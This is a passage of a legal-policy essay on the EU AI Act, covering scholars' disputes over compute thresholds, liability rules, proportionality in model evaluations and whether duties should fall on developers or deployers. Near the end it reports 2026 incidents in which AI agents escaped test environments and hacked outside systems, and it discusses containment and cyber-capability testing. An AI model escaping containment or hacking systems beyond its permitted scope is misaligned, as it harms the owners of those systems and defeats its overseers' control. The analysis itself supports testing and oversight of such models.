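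In the journal article, the co-authors work within the enacted classes. They call the revised rules "a positive step" and ask for additional criteria that reflect real situations of use, or for classes linked to broad fields of application like those in Annex III. They still object to compute as a criterion, so this looks more like an adjustment to a finished law than a change of mind. They say that the text had become stable and that improvements would have to come in later stages.

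They suggest adding the criteria through delegated acts, by which the Commission amends or supplements technical parts of a law, or by drafting standards. Delegated acts could work, at least in part, because Article 52(4) lets the Commission specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, and Article 51(3) lets it amend the threshold and add benchmarks. It is uncertain whether "updating" could include adding a criterion about the field of use. Standards are less suitable because they help providers meet their duties and do not determine which providers have them.

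Even with the power to exempt models used in lower-risk areas such as video games, the co-authors' example, the Commission would struggle to apply the exemption. A studio may use a model to write dialogue while an employer uses the same model to assess job applicants. The exemption makes sense for the studio's game or for a model licensed only to studios, but not for a model that anyone can use over the internet.

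### Why the classes matter for compensation

Novelli and colleagues raise the classification problem because it affects people seeking compensation. In September 2022 the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Someone harmed by an AI system usually can't see how it works, and the company holds the evidence. Under the proposal, a court could order the company to disclose evidence and presume a breach of its duty of care if the company refused. A second presumption would have helped the claimant show that the fault caused the harmful output. The co-authors read the proposal as limiting both aids to high-risk systems.

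Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a named person, who then loses a job offer. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so on that reading the claimant gets no help. The co-authors would extend disclosure and the presumption of causation to all general-purpose models, with exemptions for low-risk ones. The company would have to provide an incident report giving the exact time, and perhaps the conversation logs and an outside audit. It would also have to show that its training data were representative and well documented. The co-authors also want the law to encourage developers to report possible harm themselves, because people who don't know that AI has harmed them cannot sue.

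They argue that every provider, including those with open licences, must already keep thorough records under the AI Act, so a failure to produce them is suspicious. The mistake about Article 53(2) weakens this argument, because the provider of an open-source model without systemic risk does not have to prepare the technical documentation. Such a provider also never sees the conversations of users who run the model on their own computers. The co-authors also acknowledge that the Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to log events continuously. The argument works for a company that runs its own chatbot, but much less well for a developer that publishes a model for others to download.

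The proposal can no longer be enacted through the AI Liability Directive. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Each member state's law still governs claims based on fault.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, did pass. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence whatever the system's risk level under the AI Act, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. On these points the co-authors have what they wanted. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. It does not compensate the person who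 lost a job over an invented conviction, or an applicant for discrimination alone. The abandoned directive would have covered violations of fundamental rights, the harms Casolari and his co-authors write about most.

### The model rules in late 2026

Independent experts submitted the code of practice to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) followed on 18 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

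They also settle when a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. As a rule, it does so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the adaptation would have to use more than 10^25. Most companies that fine-tune a model for hiring or medicine will therefore never become its provider, however much they change its risks in that field. Compute again decides who has duties, and the co-authors' objection about context applies here with some force.

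The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for providers of models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, providers develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, which brings a form of scenario analysis into the duties on models. These scenarios concern dangers such as large cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, not uses such as marking school essays. A provider may comply without following the code, but then has to show the Commission that its alternative is adequate. Unlike an official standard, the code does not give a legal presumption of conformity. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

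Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may also cover models a company never releases to the public.

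The Digital Omnibus, which took effect in late July 2026, did not change the classification rules. In Osborne Clarke's text of 30 July, the threshold is still 10^25 operations and Annex XIII still lists the same seven criteria. The Act's definition refers to "the most advanced models", so a fixed threshold fits it less well each year as those models improve. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

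One amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models, the National Law Review reports. For those systems, one authority can examine both the model and the product. But until the postponed Annex III duties start in December 2027, an employer that uses a language model to rank applicants does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, even though the Commission can fine the model's provider for breaching its own duties.

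## Whether duties should attach to the model or its use: other EU law scholars compared

Like Casolari and his co-authors, other EU law scholars began with the problem of a model that has no intended purpose. Some concluded that the law should put duties on the model's developer from the start.

### A separate category or a concrete use

Three months before the co-authors' first working paper, Helberger and Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (February 2023) that duties which begin only when somebody puts a model to a high-risk use come "too late", because by then any bias, privacy violation or unlawfully copied material in the model has spread into many applications. Under the draft then being discussed, providers could also avoid the high-risk duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions.

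Helberger, a law scholar in Amsterdam, and Diakopoulos, a communication and computer science scholar at Northwestern University, also rejected the blanket high-risk label because it could lead to over-regulation. They proposed a "general-risk category" with duties suited to such models. The draft's data rules, for instance, covered completeness, accuracy and bias, but a model trained on text from all over the internet also raises the question of whether its developer may use people's work without asking or paying them. The final Act has roughly the structure they proposed, with separate duties for models alongside the high-risk rules.

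Philipp Hacker, who later co-wrote with Casolari, took the opposite view at the time. Hacker (2022) wanted high-risk rules to apply to foundation models only in specific high-risk uses. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, defended this with an analogy from product safety law, which sets strict standards for a screw used in a spaceship but does not require every screw in a DIY shop to meet them. Hacker (2023) made the argument to a German Bundestag committee that May in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*. He said Parliament's draft would make developers assess "hypothetical risks that may never materialize", and he feared that only the largest companies could afford to comply.

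Hacker, Engel and Mauer still wanted developers to have duties, and proposed minimum standards for every large generative model, covering transparency, selected data duties, cybersecurity, content moderation and sustainability. Formal risk management would apply only to concrete high-risk uses. A third set of rules would give companies along the supply chain the information they need to comply, so that the maker of a hiring tool could learn how the developer had trained the underlying model. The scenario method that Casolari and his co-authors propose would fit well into the risk management part of this scheme.

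Martin Ebers, professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, is closest to Casolari and his co-authors on where duties belong. His *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the Act's category of general-purpose models is inconsistent with a risk-based approach, which he thinks should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. The Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market or on society as a whole, not by the probability of harm. Ebers thinks that nobody can quantify such a risk the way they can the Act's other risks, so providers cannot know what to look for. Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) similarly argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about these models instead of resolving it.

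The code of practice of July 2025 has since given providers more guidance on which dangers to assess. The probability of a major cyberattack is still hard to estimate, but so is the probability of discrimination in the co-authors' matrix. Ebers discloses support for the paper from CCIA Europe, an industry association whose members include large technology companies. His conclusion would lighten those companies' duties.

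Ebers also argues that an interference with a fundamental right is either lawful or unlawful, so a regulator can't rank violations from trivial to serious. This objection counts against Casolari and his co-authors, whose matrix and formula depend on such rankings. They could answer that courts already consider how serious an interference is when deciding whether it is lawful, as Alexy's method describes. That answer supports the proportionality formula better than it supports the matrix, where a serious violation can count as minimal risk because it is unlikely.

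### Hacker after the trilogue

Hacker (2023) argued for more duties on models within two days of the political agreement of December 2023. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, he called the minimum standards "extremely toothless" and wrote that correcting an error a thousand times in deployment was worse than correcting it once at the source. He relied on the least-cost avoider principle from law and economics, under which the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

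He wanted every developer of a foundation model to carry out red teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm. He also wanted to lower the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^24 operations and to ban the open release of capable models, starting at about 10^23 operations. By the estimates given earlier, this ban would have stopped Meta from publishing even the smallest of the three Llama 3.1 models. He repeated most of these proposals in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), adding that the ban should last at least until developers better understood how to build safety features that users cannot remove.

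Hacker had partly changed his view. He had already asked for cybersecurity and content moderation at the model level, and he did not withdraw his claim that formal high-risk management belongs with concrete uses. But compulsory testing of every model for help with malware or chemical weapons is close to the general risk assessment he had opposed in May. He had also become less worried about cost, and now cited a study by the Future Society, a think tank, that estimated compliance costs at roughly 1 percent of total development costs for models such as the ChatGPT of the time.

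A few weeks later he and Casolari, with others, co-wrote the working paper that urged legislators to drop the compute tiers. Both proposals would narrow the gap between a handful of closely regulated models and all the rest, but Hacker's own proposal uses compute to draw a stricter line, while the joint paper rejects it as a measure of risk.

### When it is cheaper to fix the model

Hacker's screw and his thousand repairs look like opposite arguments, but they make different assumptions about how many customers a fault affects. Say that correcting a fault in the model costs F, correcting it in one deployment costs d, and n deployers need the correction. Correcting the model is cheaper if:

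F < n × d

Suppose F is €1 million and d is €5,000. If the fault matters to 1,000 deployers, they would spend €5 million in total, so the developer should fix it. If it matters to only 100, they would spend €500,000, half the cost of fixing it at the source. A security hole in the model is likely to matter to enough deployers to justify a fix by the developer, but a weakness in judging job interviews may not.

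The comparison also assumes that either side can fix the problem, when often only one can. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it or remove a dangerous capability, and the developer cannot have a recruiter check the hiring tool's scores.

Misuse is the clearest case for placing duties on the model. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with writing malware will not first describe a risk scenario and rate it. The Act's duties for deployers do not reach private individuals anyway, because they exclude personal, non-professional use, as Wachter (2024) notes in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*. Criminal law can punish such a person afterwards, but only the provider can make the model refuse, or find out before release that it doesn't.

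A defender of use-based duties can reply that the same capability often has good and bad uses. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. If the law holds the developer responsible for every possible misuse, the developer may weaken the model for everyone, and a rival with more lawyers may gain the market. On this view, who has access, for what purpose and under what supervision matters more than the capability itself. This is a good argument for letting a hospital or a security firm use a capable model under its own safeguards. It doesn't justify exempting the developer from testing what the model can do, since the hospital and the firm need the results to choose those safeguards.

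### What sorts the models

Few of these scholars defend the compute threshold, but they disagree about what should replace it. De Gregorio, Muto and Sartor (2025), in *GPAI e AI Act*, call it reductive and expect it to become obsolete quickly. They list almost the same gaps as Casolari and his co-authors, and add that the threshold may overstate the risk of large models. Sartor teaches in Casolari's department at Bologna. Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, also recommends changing the threshold.

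Ebers makes several of the same complaints and adds the political one that France and Germany lobbied to keep their own companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold. He wants the Commission to use its delegated powers to supplement or replace the operation count with benchmarks. Casolari and his co-authors want it to use the same powers to add criteria about the field of use. A benchmark would measure what the model can do, which is closer to the Act's definition of systemic risk.

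Helberger and Diakopoulos emphasised scale of use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, and they wanted providers of very large generative models to monitor systemic risks, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the biggest online platforms. Counting users would capture a popular but weak chatbot that spreads false medical advice. But a model has no users before its release, so until then a regulator has to rely on test results and on facts about how the developer built it, including compute.

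Compute is therefore a useful early filter, even though it is a poor measure of danger. Where to set the threshold is a separate question. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to the threshold update that experts and governments wanted. Hacker's threshold of 10^24 would add many more, including the medium Llama 3.1 model of 2024.

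### Who assesses the risk

Casolari and his co-authors would have public bodies set the terms of the assessment and national authorities rate the scenarios. Under the enacted rules, the provider assesses its own model and the Commission supervises. Helberger and Diakopoulos also expected providers to do the monitoring, but they worried about how much the companies were already deciding alone. OpenAI had its own list of riskier uses, including healthcare and finance, and the provider of the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibited far more than the Act did. Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore wanted regulators to check whether such contract terms were fair and adequate. Casolari raises much the same concern about private intermediaries in his own chapter.

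Wachter and Hacker would rely more on outsiders. Wachter blames lobbying by technology companies and member states for the Act's dependence on self-certification, and recommends external audits and third-party conformity assessment. Hacker wanted outside red teams to test models with systemic risk, and a right of access for vetted researchers to verify the companies' results.

De Gregorio and colleagues are less confident that anyone can do this well. They consider current evaluations and audits structurally incomplete, because auditors have trouble getting access to models and data and because nobody has good methods for estimating effects on society. They also see tension in having the Commission's AI Office supervise models while national authorities supervise most systems. The co-authors' plan would increase that tension, because an authority in Rome, for example, might have to rate a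 use of a model when most of the evidence was in Brussels.

### Proportionality in model evaluations

The Commission's AI Office has started to consider how much testing it may demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, report the results of workshops that the office convened. Several of the authors work there, though they write in a personal capacity. They apply the three parts of the EU's proportionality principle to a duty to evaluate a model:

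- **Suitability:** the evaluation must provide enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- **Necessity:** no other evaluation may be at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes the cost of designing and running the evaluation and its interference with the provider's business, infrastructure or users.
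- **Balancing:** the burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information, given how risky the model seems, how certain that estimate is and how much the provider can bear.

Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing evaluation methods:

| Method | Set-up | What it can show | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
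| HonestCyberEval | The model sees the code segments that contain planted flaws | Failure is informative; success is only a weak sign of danger | Low |
| BountyBench | Wider range of tasks, closer to how security experts work | Gradual differences in ability, and where the model fails | Higher, with several systems to set up |
| CyberGym | Many varied flaws, from discovery to exploitation | The most realistic and statistically reliable result | Apparently the highest |

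Each of the three has a use, because it provides some level of information that the others cannot provide with less burden. A regulator could therefore start with the least burdensome one and require the next only if the model performs well or there are other signs of danger.

Mougan and colleagues do not cite Casolari and his co-authors, but both groups use the same three-part test, work from a specific scenario and leave the final weighing to human judgment. Casolari and his co-authors use the test to weigh one value against another, such as safety against privacy, and so decide whether a use has the right risk level. Mougan and colleagues instead weigh information against burden to decide how thoroughly a provider must examine its model. They consider an affected person's rights only indirectly, through the estimated severity of harm.

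The newer method suits general-purpose models better in two respects. The co-authors leave the reliability of the premises out of their formula, whereas Mougan and colleagues make confidence in the risk estimate central and think precaution strongly favours testing until that confidence is adequate. Mougan and colleagues also compare alternatives systematically, while the co-authors approve a ban on software that predicts reoffending without testing the high-risk level as an alternative. But Mougan and colleagues offer no way to choose between a ban and a lighter regime once they have the results, and the co-authors at least attempt one.

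Their account of burden leaves out the danger that a test poses to outsiders. More realistic tests may give a model longer run times and access to tools, so a model that is good at hacking could do more harm if containment fails.

### The agents that left their test environments

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that containment failed in 2026, when AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

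These incidents are hard to regulate under a law that relies on intended purpose. No customer existed to carry a deployer's duties, and Annex III does not list testing a model's abilities as a field. The harm came from what the agents could do and from weak containment. De Gregorio and colleagues had listed loss of control over autonomous agents in 2025 as a risk separate from misuse and malfunction.

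Casolari and his co-authors developed their method before these events, but it can describe them. The hazard is an agent that can hack, the exposed values include the property and privacy of the other systems' owners, their vulnerability includes unpatched software, and the response is the barrier around the test. But someone must have a duty to make this assessment before the test begins, and only the developer can make it then.

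A defender of use-based duties could answer that running the test is itself a use, so the law should regulate the experiment. Rules for microbiology laboratories similarly prescribe how to contain dangerous work, but they also classify microbes by how dangerous they are, since studying baker's yeast doesn't require a sealed laboratory. A rule on AI tests would likewise need some measure of the model's capability to determine which tests require strict containment. The incidents therefore support duties on the developers of capable models, with scenarios as part of those duties.

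None of this helps if the Act does not apply to the tests, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the research exemption covers them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The companies could argue that an accidental escape doesn't meet this definition because they meant their agents to stay inside the test environment.

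The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The reference to development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The answer may also depend on which models the agents used, because the exemption for work before release is difficult to invoke for a model that was already on the EU market.

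In his 2023 statement, Hacker called the limits of the research exemption "somewhat ambiguous", but he was referring to academics who publish models in open repositories. Hacker, Engel and Mauer had written that the exemption arguably ends when a developer releases a model to the public. On that reading, a company could test a dangerous unreleased model without any duties under the Act, whether the Act attached duties to models or to uses. The owners of the hacked systems would have to rely on other laws, such as national rules on computer crime and compensation.
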